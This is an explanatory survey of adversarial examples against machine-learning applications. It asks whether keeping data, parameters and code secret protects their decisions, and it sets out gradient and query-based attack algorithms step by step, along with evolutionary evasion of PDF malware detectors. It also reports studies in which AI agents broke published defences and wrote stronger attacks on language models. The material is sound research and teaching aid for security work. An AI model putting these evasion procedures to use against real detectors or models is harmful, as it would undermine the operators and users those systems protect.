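# Adversarial examples against AI applications, and the protection of data and source code

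## AI applications, adversarial examples and what an attacker may know

An adversarial example is an input altered or built to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output. It can be a spam message reworded to pass a mail filter, a forged document, or a road sign with stickers on it. Researchers described such attacks on spam filters in 2004, and the subject grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found how to fool neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, reports that more than 11,000 papers on the subject appeared between 2021 and July 2024.

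An attacker who has the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training, also called weights), its training data or its source code can usually find adversarial examples more easily than one who has none of these. Security guides, including an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, therefore recommend that operators keep the parameters, data and code confidential. This advice assumes that confidentiality protects the correctness of the application's decisions. Whether it does depends on which parts of the application an attacker can reach and what the attacker knows.

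### One file on its way through a detector

An AI application is a complete product or service that uses a trained model. It includes the model, the code around it, its data and its interface. *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, likewise distinguishes the overall system, including its sensors, from the neural network at its core.

A detector for malicious PDF files shows the parts at work. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a study that dates from 2013 despite its later posting, trained several such detectors on a collection of 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. Put one of them behind a mail server, and an attachment passes through these stages:

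1. **Raw input.** The PDF arrives. The format allows embedded scripts and even whole programs, so it carries malware well.
2. **Preprocessing.** Code turns the raw input into numbers. Here it reads the file's structure and counts how often each keyword occurs; a keyword marks the type of an embedded object.
3. **Features.** These are the measured properties on which the model bases its decision, in this case about 100 keyword counts, each capped at 100.
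4. **Score.** The model combines the features into a single number. A linear model multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds up the results.
5. **Threshold and decision.** A score at or above the threshold means "malicious", a score below it "legitimate".
6. **Action.** The mail server quarantines the attachment or delivers it.

The choice of threshold is both a business and a technical decision. Biggio and colleagues measured their detectors at the threshold where 0.5% of harmless files raise a false alarm. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that makers of malware detectors often set a high threshold because harmless files far outnumber malicious ones, so even a low false-alarm rate would overwhelm users. A high threshold makes evasion easier, since an attacker only needs to get a file's score below it.

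An outside attacker normally controls only the file, and can change the keyword counts only by changing the file, not by entering numbers directly into the model. Many published attacks on image classifiers assume such direct access. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a digital data feed, where the attacker sets individual pixel values, from a physical one, where the attacker has to place an object in front of the camera.

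At the output end, an outsider may see some or all of the result. Some services return a score for every possible class, some for the top few, and some only a label. An autonomous car reveals only the path it takes. More detail makes attacks easier, although the Federal Office for Information Security warns that a bare decision may still be enough for an attack. The stages in between run on the operator's machines, except in products that customers install themselves. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 published attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of a model that sits encrypted in a protected area of the attacker's own processor. The parameters stay hidden, but nobody can limit how many inputs the attacker tries.

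### Definitions: target, budget, success rate

Suppose a classifier f receives an input x with true label c(x), and an attacker adds a change δ to the input. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, so that f(x + δ) ≠ c(x). A targeted attack succeeds only if f(x + δ) equals a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. The two are equivalent for a malicious file given to a PDF detector, because the file has only one possible wrong label. They differ in face recognition, where a wanted person only needs to go unrecognised, while an intruder must pass as a specific employee. An attacker may also want to change only part of the output. Assion and colleagues describe an attack on a car's vision system that removes the pedestrians from the model's output and leaves the rest of the street unchanged.

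The perturbation budget is the largest change that the attacker may make, usually written ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where the bars stand for some measure of distance. The choice of measure affects what the attack looks like. If the budget limits the change to any single pixel, or the Euclidean distance, attacks tend to spread a faint disturbance over the whole picture. If it limits the sum of all changes, they alter a few pixels heavily, which Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, describe as looking like grains of salt and pepper. For the PDF detector, this sum is the number of keywords that the attacker adds.

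The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. The corresponding measure for the defender is robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. Both figures depend on the budget and on the kind of attacker assumed. An attack with an unlimited budget always succeeds eventually, so testers then report the smallest change that was enough. *Back in Black* (2021), a review of 20 papers on attacks without inside knowledge, warns that success rates from different papers are comparable only where the papers assume the same kind of attacker.

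### Why "a few invisible pixels" is too narrow

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign a photograph to a chosen wrong class, and found changes that a viewer could hardly see. In one set of pictures, the network classified every image as an ostrich after changes averaging 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of the changes did not explain the errors. On handwritten digits, the network still got about half right under random noise so strong that people could barely read them, but got none right after computed changes roughly sixteen times smaller.

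The definition still reflects this origin. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input produced by a small, well-crafted perturbation. That restriction is sensible for studying how networks behave, but for security, Biggio and Roli call the idea that the change should be minimal the main misconception about such attacks. An attacker has no reason to change as little as possible. A file that scores just below the detection threshold is caught as soon as the operator lowers it slightly, so a sensible attacker changes the file as much as the constraints allow and aims for a confident wrong answer.

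An attacker must preserve the purpose of the input, so the possible changes depend on the kind of input. A malicious file must still open and do its harm. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, but adding objects is easy because the format lets anyone append a new version to an existing file. The attacker can therefore raise any keyword count but not lower it. Even so, Biggio and colleagues found that 5 to 10 additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear detector when the attacker knew the model fully. The additions could be comments or pages that look blank. In program files, an attacker can insert instructions that never run. A spam message has to stay readable.

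A sticker on a road sign is harder to make work than a change to a digital image, because it must work at different distances and angles, in changing light and despite the camera's flaws. The attacker also cannot change the background behind the sign. Pixel distance is a poor measure of what people notice, since a shifted or slightly deformed picture can be far from the original pixel by pixel and still look the same to a person, as the Federal Office for Information Security points out.

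An attacker who has calculated which features would fool the model may still have to make a real object that has them. This is simple with keyword counts, but with more complex features, such as statistics over short runs of bytes, there may be no easy way to turn the numbers back into a working file. Vassilev and colleagues report that methods developed for images often produce impossible inputs in network security for this reason. Keeping the preprocessing code secret adds to the difficulty, because an attacker who has it can at least check each attempt on their own computer.

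### Altered inputs, poisoned data and break-ins

An adversarial example causes a wrong answer through the input alone, without changing the application's model, code or server. Specialists also call this evasion. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data before the application goes into use, so that the resulting model misbehaves. Backdoor attacks combine the two. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later includes it in an input to the finished model, which then gives the answer the attacker chose.

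An attacker who breaks into the mail server needs none of this, and can simply switch the filter off or change its verdict. Vassilev and colleagues leave such intrusions to ordinary cybersecurity. Copying the training data or the model file changes no decisions at the time, but it may give an intruder what a stronger attack needs later. Vassilev and colleagues write that access to data, source code or parameters can be "crucial" even for an attacker who cannot modify them. The confidentiality of a file can therefore affect the correctness of a decision. However, stopping people from reading a dataset does not by itself stop a supplier from adding bad examples to it.

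### What there is to know

Biggio and Roli split the attacker's knowledge into four components: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm together with the objective it minimises, and the parameters. In practice, the list should also include the defences and the preprocessing, which determines how a change to the file changes the features. The Federal Office for Information Security notes that "white-box" once meant knowing everything about the model, and came to include knowing its defences only after researchers began to design attacks around them. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence in place is called an adaptive attack.

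"Source code" can include several items on this list. A company's repository may hold the preprocessing, the training code and the defences, while the parameters are stored in a separate file and the training data in a database, so any one of the three can leak without the others.

The usual three labels sum up how much of the list the attacker has:

| | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
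| Training data | usually | sometimes | no, in principle |
| Features and preprocessing | yes | usually | guessed |
| Learning algorithm, training code | yes | usually | guessed |
| Parameters | yes | usually not | no |
| Defences | yes, in newer work | varies | no |
| Answers to own queries | yes | often | usually |

Definitions of grey-box and white-box attackers vary between authors. Vassilev and colleagues call an attacker grey-box if they have the model and its parameters but not the training data. Many attack papers would call the same attacker white-box, because a gradient method needs only the model's structure and parameters to calculate which way to change the input.

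Attackers who don't have the model's parameters can train or obtain a substitute model, work out an adversarial example on it, and hope that the example also fools the target. If it does, the example is said to transfer. If the application answers queries, attackers can also use the answers to rebuild the model or make a close copy, which is called model extraction. Training data and training code are useful to attackers mainly because they help them make a better substitute.

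Even a black-box attacker knows something about the target, which is why Biggio and Roli object to the phrase "zero knowledge". Anyone who attacks an animal classifier knows that it was trained on pictures of animals and takes pixels as input. A malware author must at least find out whether a detector inspects a program's code or monitors the program as it runs, because inserting code that never executes has no effect on the second kind.

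A bigger problem is that "black-box" papers make assumptions about the attacker's knowledge without stressing them. Suya and colleagues sorted their 164 attacks by how closely the attacker's data resembled the target's. Among attacks that send no queries, researchers had most explored the setting where the attacker's data, or the data used to train a ready-made substitute model, matches the target's training data or comes from the same distribution. Suya and colleagues considered a setting with no overlap closest to real commercial services, because companies keep their data private. They found no published attack for what they considered perhaps the most realistic case, in which the attacker has plenty of data that is only roughly similar. Papers can also assume knowledge of the training code without stressing it, by using a substitute with the same architecture and training recipe as the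 target.

A high success rate in such a paper is therefore weak evidence that secrecy fails, because the attacker already has a good substitute for the secret. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a stricter "no-box" setting, in which the attacker has neither the training data nor the model's outputs, only a few samples that the model probably classifies correctly. The paper argues that the samples must be few because an attacker with as many as the operator has could train a similar model, and withholding the training data would then serve no purpose.

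Keeping the original dataset secret gives operators less protection than it seems to when similar data is easy to gather. For self-driving cars, Assion and colleagues assume that an attacker can at least get similar data, since anybody can film traffic. Data similar to a bank's fraud records is presumably much harder to get.

### An old question about secrecy

The claim that keeping data and source code confidential protects an AI application's decisions has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that an attacker without the data and code cannot produce working adversarial examples. The weak form is that the attacker can, but with more effort, more queries or a lower success rate. People often switch between the two in arguments.

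Research on adversarial examples and on what an attacker may know goes back to spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed that spammers and fraudsters actively manipulate the data that classifiers see. They calculated an attacker's best strategy, assuming that the attacker knew the classifier perfectly. A year later, Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. They gave efficient procedures for learning enough about a hidden linear classifier to defeat it, and tried them on spam data. Their results suggested that keeping a classifier secret was not enough to protect it, at least for simple models.

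A model's complexity does not reliably hide its workings from an attacker. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious PDFs against a nonlinear detector. They suspected that the nonlinear transformation hid the true features from the attacker. Biggio and Roli explain that the strategy was suited to linear models, and that a gradient attack designed for nonlinear ones succeeded. Šrndić and Laskov had helped develop that attack too. It was only slightly less successful when the attacker had 100 files of their own instead of the real training set and parameters, though this attacker still knew the features and the type of model.

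Szegedy and colleagues extended the study of adversarial examples to deep networks at the end of 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) soon pointed out that linear classifiers are vulnerable too. Szegedy and colleagues also found that a fairly large share of their adversarial examples fooled networks trained on entirely different examples, which suggested that an attacker might not need the original training data. However, they tested this by splitting one public collection of handwritten digits into two halves of 30,000 and training networks on separate halves. Both halves came from the same source, and few attackers can count on having data from the same source as a company's private data.

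## Computing a manipulated input with full knowledge of the model

An attacker who has a model's structure and parameters can calculate which changes to an input will push the model towards a wrong answer. The calculation uses the same mathematics that developers use to train the model.

### The gradient and the one-step attack

During training, a program computes the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is on each example. The loss is written L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the parameters, x for the input and y for the correct label. It is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability, and large when that probability is low. The program calculates how a slight increase in each parameter would change the loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

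The attacker does the same calculation but keeps the parameters fixed and varies the input. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, a list with one entry for each number in the input. If an entry is positive, raising the corresponding input number increases the model's error, and if it is negative, lowering that number does. The size of the entry shows how strong the effect is. Standard machine-learning software computes the whole list in one forward and one backward pass through the model, without the training data or the training code.

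The simplest attack that uses the gradient is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

1. Run the model on x and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to x.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1.
4. Move every input number by ε in the direction of its sign.
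5. Bring any number that has left the valid range back to its edge.

The perturbation budget ε here limits the change to each number in the input, so the attack changes every number by the full ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and moves the input in the opposite direction, to reduce that loss.

### A fraud scorer with four inputs

An insurer might score claims for fraud with a small linear model. Code scales four facts about each claim to numbers between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each number by a weight, sums the results and adds a bias of −1.

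| Input | Weight | Original | Altered | Effect on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount claimed | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Years as a customer | −1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Claims in the past year | 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Supporting documents | −2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

For the original claim the sum is 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.5 − 0.6 − 1 = 0.7. This is the log-odds z, which the model converts into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The score is 0.668, and the insurer flags every claim that scores 0.5 or more.

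If the claim is fraudulent, the gradient of the usual loss is −(1 − 0.668) times the weights, or about (−0.66, 0.33, −1.00, 0.66). Each component has the opposite sign to its weight, so with a budget of 0.1, the attacker lowers the first and third inputs and raises the other two. The log-odds fall by 0.8 to −0.1, the score falls to 0.475, and the claim passes. No other change within this budget lowers the score more, because FGSM is exact for this type of model.

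If the attacker gets one sign wrong and lowers the years as a customer instead of raising them, the log-odds fall only to 0.1 and the score to 0.525, so the insurer still flags the claim. Only one of the 16 ways to move the four inputs up or down by 0.1 avoids the flag.

This overstates how well secret weights protect the insurer. A fraudster could guess that a smaller amount and more documents look less suspicious, and could recover the weights of such a simple scorer by querying it. Guessing is much harder when the inputs are pixels, because it isn't obvious which way to change each one.

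The advantage of knowing the signs also grows with the number of inputs. If d inputs all have weights of the same size w, an informed attacker can make every change push the same way and move the log-odds by ε·w·d. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical movement is only ε·w·√d. The informed attacker therefore moves the log-odds about √d times as far, which is a factor of 2 for four inputs, 28 for a 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digit, and about 518 for a 299 by 299 pixel colour photograph. This helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues found computed changes so much more damaging than far stronger random noise.

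### How well one step works on real models

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that FGSM raised a linear model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, with a budget of a quarter of the range from black to white. The model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives error rates of 63 to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for budgets from 2 to 32. Increasing the budget sixteenfold added very little, which suggests that the direction of a single step soon stops being useful as the step gets larger.

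A neural network is not linear, so its gradient is strictly valid only at the point where the attacker computed it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that networks are close enough to linear for this not to matter much. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this argument and found that networks are less linear in the FGSM direction than in random ones. However, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) found that the score for the wanted class changes almost in a straight line between an image and its adversarial version. Both findings can be true, because many short segments with slightly different slopes can form a nearly straight line. An attacker can still do better by recomputing the gradient as the input changes.

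### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the input after t steps, and Π is the projection, which brings the input back within the budget if it has moved outside.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point.
3. Move every number by α in the direction of its sign.
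4. If a number is now more than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit, and keep it within the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.
6. Start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD on handwritten digits for 40 steps of 0.01, with a budget of 0.3. They tested the attack on networks hardened by training on adversarial examples. One such network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered small colour photographs, 56.1% after FGSM and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated its robust accuracy by about ten percentage points.

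Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD was missing much stronger attacks by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. For each image, the final losses were all close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out rare, isolated points with a far higher loss.

Testers now often use AutoAttack, a package of four attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) explains that two of them are versions of PGD that set their own step size, so the tester only has to choose how long they run. AutoAttack finds some weaknesses that PGD misses. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for hardened ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 4/255. One was 79.1% accurate on unaltered images, 55.6% under 100 steps of PGD and 53.1% under AutoAttack.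 For another, the gap between the two attacks was six points. PGD therefore gives a good, but not guaranteed, estimate of what an informed attacker can do.

### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the most damaging change within it. Carlini and Wagner instead fix the wrong label and look for the smallest change that produces it. Their attack minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

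where δ is the change, and f measures how far the wanted class is behind the leading one. Once the wanted class leads, f is zero or negative. The constant c sets the balance between the two aims. If it is too small, the attack stays close to the original and fails, and if it is too large, the attack succeeds with an unnecessarily big change. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works, in 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each. The attacker can also demand that the wanted class lead by a set margin, which gives a more confident wrong answer.

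For the fraud scorer, the smallest change in Euclidean distance that reaches the decision boundary is |z|/‖w‖ = 0.7/√18, or about 0.165. The attacker changes each input in proportion to its weight, so the input for claims in the past year changes most, by about 0.12. A slightly larger change in the same direction makes the manipulated input pass.

The calculation treats a pixel value as any number between 0 and 1, but an image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the result must be rounded. This is a problem when the changes to the image are very small, and *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) points out that rounding can undo an attack. Carlini and Wagner rounded first and then, where necessary, adjusted one pixel value at a time. This method never failed in their tests, and their attacks succeeded on every image they tried. They could fool the image classifier Inception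 v3 by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, which nobody could see.

### What source code adds to the parameters

All these formulas are for an attacker who can enter numbers directly into the model. In a complete application, preprocessing code T runs first, so the attacker has to find a raw input z close to the original x for which the decision on T(z) differs from the decision on T(x). *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) states the problem in this form. An attacker who has the parameters but not the code may compute the model's gradient correctly and still fail to find such a z.

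The attacker knows from the parameters of the insurer's scorer to lower the first input from 0.6 to 0.5. If the code divides the amount by €10,000, this means claiming €5,000 instead of €6,000, but someone without the code has to guess the scale. The fourth input might count all attached files or only those that the code recognises as invoices. If it counts only invoices, adding photographs doesn't change it. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) note in *Adversarial Examples* that attacks on older kinds of models require knowledge of feature extraction, while deep networks usually take nearly raw data, so this is less of an obstacle to attacking them.

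The threshold may also be in the code rather than in the model file. If the insurer flags claims from 0.4 upwards, the altered claim, which scores 0.475, is still flagged. An attacker who knew this would move each input by 0.14 instead of 0.1. Exceptions in the code can make the score irrelevant. If a rule sends every claim of €5,000 or more to a human, lowering the score of such a claim is pointless. If another rule approves all claims from certain repair shops, a fraudster who has read the code can use one of those shops and ignore the model.

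Image classifiers typically crop, resize or compress a picture before they classify it. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) found that adding one such step made query-based attacks up to seven times less effective. These attacks learn about the model from small differences between images, which preprocessing tends to erase. The paper also found that an attack is much more effective when the attacker knows about the step and accounts for it. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* describes an attack designed around the scaling step and reports that most existing defences of that step are ineffective against it.

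Unknown preprocessing sometimes hinders an attacker very little. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) tested adversarial images made on a substitute model against other classifiers, with and without their normal preprocessing. The preprocessing raised the classifiers' average accuracy only from 86.16% to 87.79%. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and changes of that size probably survive resizing better than the tiny ones that query attacks use for probing.

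Code may also contain a defence that interferes with the gradient. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the output probabilities of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks known at the time from 95% to 0.5%. It did so by greatly enlarging the scores that the network's last step turns into probabilities. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, scaled those scores back down during the attack, made two other small changes, and succeeded on 96.4% of images. The defence had blocked the standard attack without removing the network's underlying weakness.

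Other steps, such as JPEG compression or reducing the number of colours, have no useful gradient because they round their input. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) describes the usual workaround, in which the attacker runs the real step when computing the model's output but treats it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. This only approximates the gradient, but well enough to defeat many simple defences.

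Two recent experiments measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested AI agents on altered images of web-shop pages. With JPEG compression as the defence, robust accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the compression and 8.3% when the attack allowed for it. With random noise as the defence, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drops are large. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) defended an image classifier with a detector for adversarial inputs. Including the detector and its threshold in the attack cut robust accuracy from 39.6% to 27.2%, still far above the 0.3% without the defence. When the attack put more weight on evading the detector, it became worse at fooling the classifier. Secrecy thus accounted for most of the protection from JPEG compression,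 but less than a third of the protection from the detector.

### Files, text and physical objects

In many applications, the attacker cannot make every change that the gradient indicates. For example, a fraudster cannot easily increase how long they have been a customer. With that input fixed, moving the other three by 0.1 brings the insurer's log-odds to 0 and the score to 0.5, which the insurer still flags, so the attacker has to change those three slightly more. *NetGuise* (2026), a method for disguising network traffic from a classifier, works within similar limits, as it can add padding or delays to the traffic.

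With files, the gradient only guides a search. Against the PDF detector, the attacker can only add whole objects. They use the gradient to rank the possible additions, make the most promising one, run the real preprocessing on the new file and check the score. Then they compute a new gradient and repeat. The check matters because one addition may change several features at once.

Text requires a similar search because one word can't be changed gradually into another. *Claudini* (2026) describes a widely used method for attacking language models. The method uses the gradient to estimate which replacements of a word or word fragment are likely to reduce the attacker's loss, tries them on the model and keeps the one that reduces it most.

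*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) treats the camera, the preprocessing and the classifier as one chain, any stage of which may weaken an attack that uses a physical object. The attacker therefore averages over many simulated views, a method called expectation over transformation. For each view, they draw a random distance, angle and brightness, simulate what the camera would record and compute the gradient. They then adjust the pattern on the object in the average direction. The change usually has to be more visible, because the same pattern must work in every view.

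Averaging can also make up for missing knowledge. An attacker who doesn't know how an application resizes images can average over several plausible methods. This works when there are few likely options, as with resizing, but is much harder for features an insurer has designed itself.

### How much expert work this takes

Computing a manipulated input is now routine when the model is undefended and its parameters are known. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) presents FGSM and PGD as an exercise for students. Defences and unfamiliar code require much more expert time, because an expert has to find out why the ordinary gradient fails and how to repair it.

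*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work. The agents received the source code of published defences for image classifiers, a working version of each defended model, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images to alter. An attack counted as a success if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The test included 51 defences in their original research code and 24 that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises.

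The agents worked through four tasks: running the model, making it possible to compute a gradient through all of it, trying FGSM, and extending that to PGD. The best agent in this version of the study used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It completed the first task for 31 of the 51 research defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Most failures therefore came before the attack. A common cause was preprocessing in ordinary Python code that the agent could not convert into a differentiable form. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

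In the conference version of their study, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that a combination of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research defences, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so today's agents can probably do at least as well.

The study also found that agents with a defence's code did no better, and sometimes did worse, when they were also given the scientific paper about it. However, the code was often hard to run. Carlini and colleagues had selected 211 papers with public code, and after a few hours of work on each they could run the defences from only 46. Outdated software libraries and missing instructions caused most of the failures. Someone who steals part of a company's code could face the same problem, although company code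 is often better documented than research code.

Agents can also improve the attack methods. In *Claudini*, agents that started with the code of more than 30 known white-box attacks on language models wrote stronger attacks. They did much worse without that code. The code that helped them most was already public, so no operator could have protected itself by keeping it secret.

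## Manipulating an application without inside knowledge

An attacker who lacks the model's parameters cannot compute the gradient directly. The attacker can still send the application many slightly different inputs and learn from its answers, attack a substitute model, or extract a copy of the original.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

Suppose the insurer's fraud scorer shows its score for each claim. An attacker can submit a claim, submit it again with a slightly smaller amount, and see how far the score moves. Changing each of the four inputs in turn takes five queries, including the original claim, and gives the whole gradient.

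The same method is far too slow for images. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers, so a single gradient would take more than a quarter of a million queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once instead:

1. Draw a random direction u, with one random number for each number in the image.
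2. Query the image moved slightly in that direction, x + σu, and the image moved the opposite way, x − σu.
3. Multiply u by the difference between the two scores for the wanted class.
4. Repeat with n random directions and average the results: g ≈ (1/2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ
5. Take a PGD step using the sign of g, then start again from the new image.

P is the score of the wanted class and σ is a small number. The estimate is noisy, but PGD only needs a roughly correct direction. Against the image classifier Inception v3, the attack produced a randomly chosen wrong label for 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries.

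Some attacks do not use the gradient. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) repeatedly picked a random direction and either added it to the image or subtracted it, guided by the score. Their attack takes fewer than 20 lines of code. Square Attack tries random square patches. According to *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025), it fooled the image classifier ResNet-50 on 99.8% of images, with an average of 401 queries. Any wrong label counted as success, which is easier to achieve than a specific one.

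### Walking along the boundary when only labels are returned

If the application returns only a label, most small changes to an input produce no visible effect. The label is informative only near the decision boundary, where a tiny change can flip it. HopSkipJump, an attack by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, therefore stays close to the boundary:

1. Start from an input that already gets the wanted label, such as a completely different picture.
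2. Blend it with the original. Use binary search, halving the interval with each query, to find the blend closest to the original that still gets the wanted label.
3. Send B tiny random variations of this blend. Count +1 for each one that keeps the wanted label and −1 for each one that loses it.
4. Average the random directions, weighted by these votes: g ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b, where φ is the vote and δ the size of the variation. The result points roughly away from the boundary, into the region with the wanted label.
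5. Take a step that way, then search back towards the original. This should reach the boundary at a point closer to the original than before.
6. Repeat until the difference from the original is small enough.

PGD changes a correctly classified input until the model misclassifies it, while HopSkipJump starts with an input the model already misclassifies and makes it look more and more like the original.

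The first attack of this kind, Boundary Attack, needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) measured how far later methods had reduced this number. The tests below used different models and budgets, so only large differences between the rows are meaningful.

| Attack | Answer from the model | Goal | Queries per image |
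|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | All scores | Chosen label | 11,550 (median) |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label and its score | Chosen label | 49,624 (median) |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label only | Chosen label | 2.7 million (median) |
| Square Attack | Scores | Any wrong label | 401 (average) |
| HopSkipJump | Label only | Any wrong label | 3,591 (median) |
| RayS | Label only | Any wrong label | 328 (median) |

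### What drives the cost

The number of queries an attack needs depends mostly on how much information each answer gives. A score shows whether a change helped and by how much, while a label usually shows only which side of the boundary the input is on. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that the best score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. RayS, a label-only attack, shows that the gap can be much smaller. It considers only changes that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount, and it flips the direction of whole rectangles at a time, which leaves far fewer possibilities to search.

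Queries also cost money. In 2018 the image-recognition company Clarifai charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after a free allowance. At that price, 11,550 queries would cost about $28, and 2.7 million would cost about $6,500 for a single image.

For spam, malware or banned pictures, getting caught may be more expensive than the queries themselves. Debenedetti and colleagues found that between 50% and 84% of the queries in label-only attacks received exactly the label that the attacker wanted to avoid. On a real platform, each of these could lead to a blocked account. They proposed counting the cost as

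cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where the Q terms count all queries and flagged queries, c₀ is the basic price of a query, and c_flagged is the much higher extra cost of being flagged.

An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by approaching the boundary from the harmless side in small steps. Only the last step of each search is then flagged, but the search takes many more queries. Debenedetti and colleagues cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3 with such changes, but for one version of HopSkipJump the number of unflagged queries rose at least 350-fold. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) notes that such attacks can send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. Neither count matters to an attacker who has bought the product and runs it on their own computer.

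### Evolving a malicious file

A PDF has to remain a working file, so an attacker can't simply move it in a random direction, as with pixels. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) instead used evolutionary search to attack two detectors, PDFrate and Hidost. Šrndić and Laskov's own attempts to evade Hidost, a nonlinear detector, had almost always failed.

The search began with a malicious PDF that both detectors caught:

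1. Make 48 variants by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing objects in the file. The new objects come from three harmless PDFs.
2. Open each variant in a virtual machine and check that it still contacts the same internet addresses as the original malware.
3. Get the detector's score for each variant.
4. Discard the variants that no longer work, and keep those that look least malicious.
5. Change these again, for up to 20 generations, until a working variant scores below the detection threshold.

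The program also saved successful sequences of changes and tried them on later files. It found working variants that evaded each detector for all 500 malicious PDFs in the test. On one desktop computer, this took an average of 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 minutes for Hidost. The program spent most of that time checking that the malware still worked. The virtual machines could check about 1,000 variants an hour, so the program checked fewer than 300 per file on average.

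Inserting a single page object was enough to get 155 of the 500 files past PDFrate. Attackers were less restricted than earlier studies had assumed. Most of the variants that evaded Hidost had both lost and gained objects, and the malware still ran.

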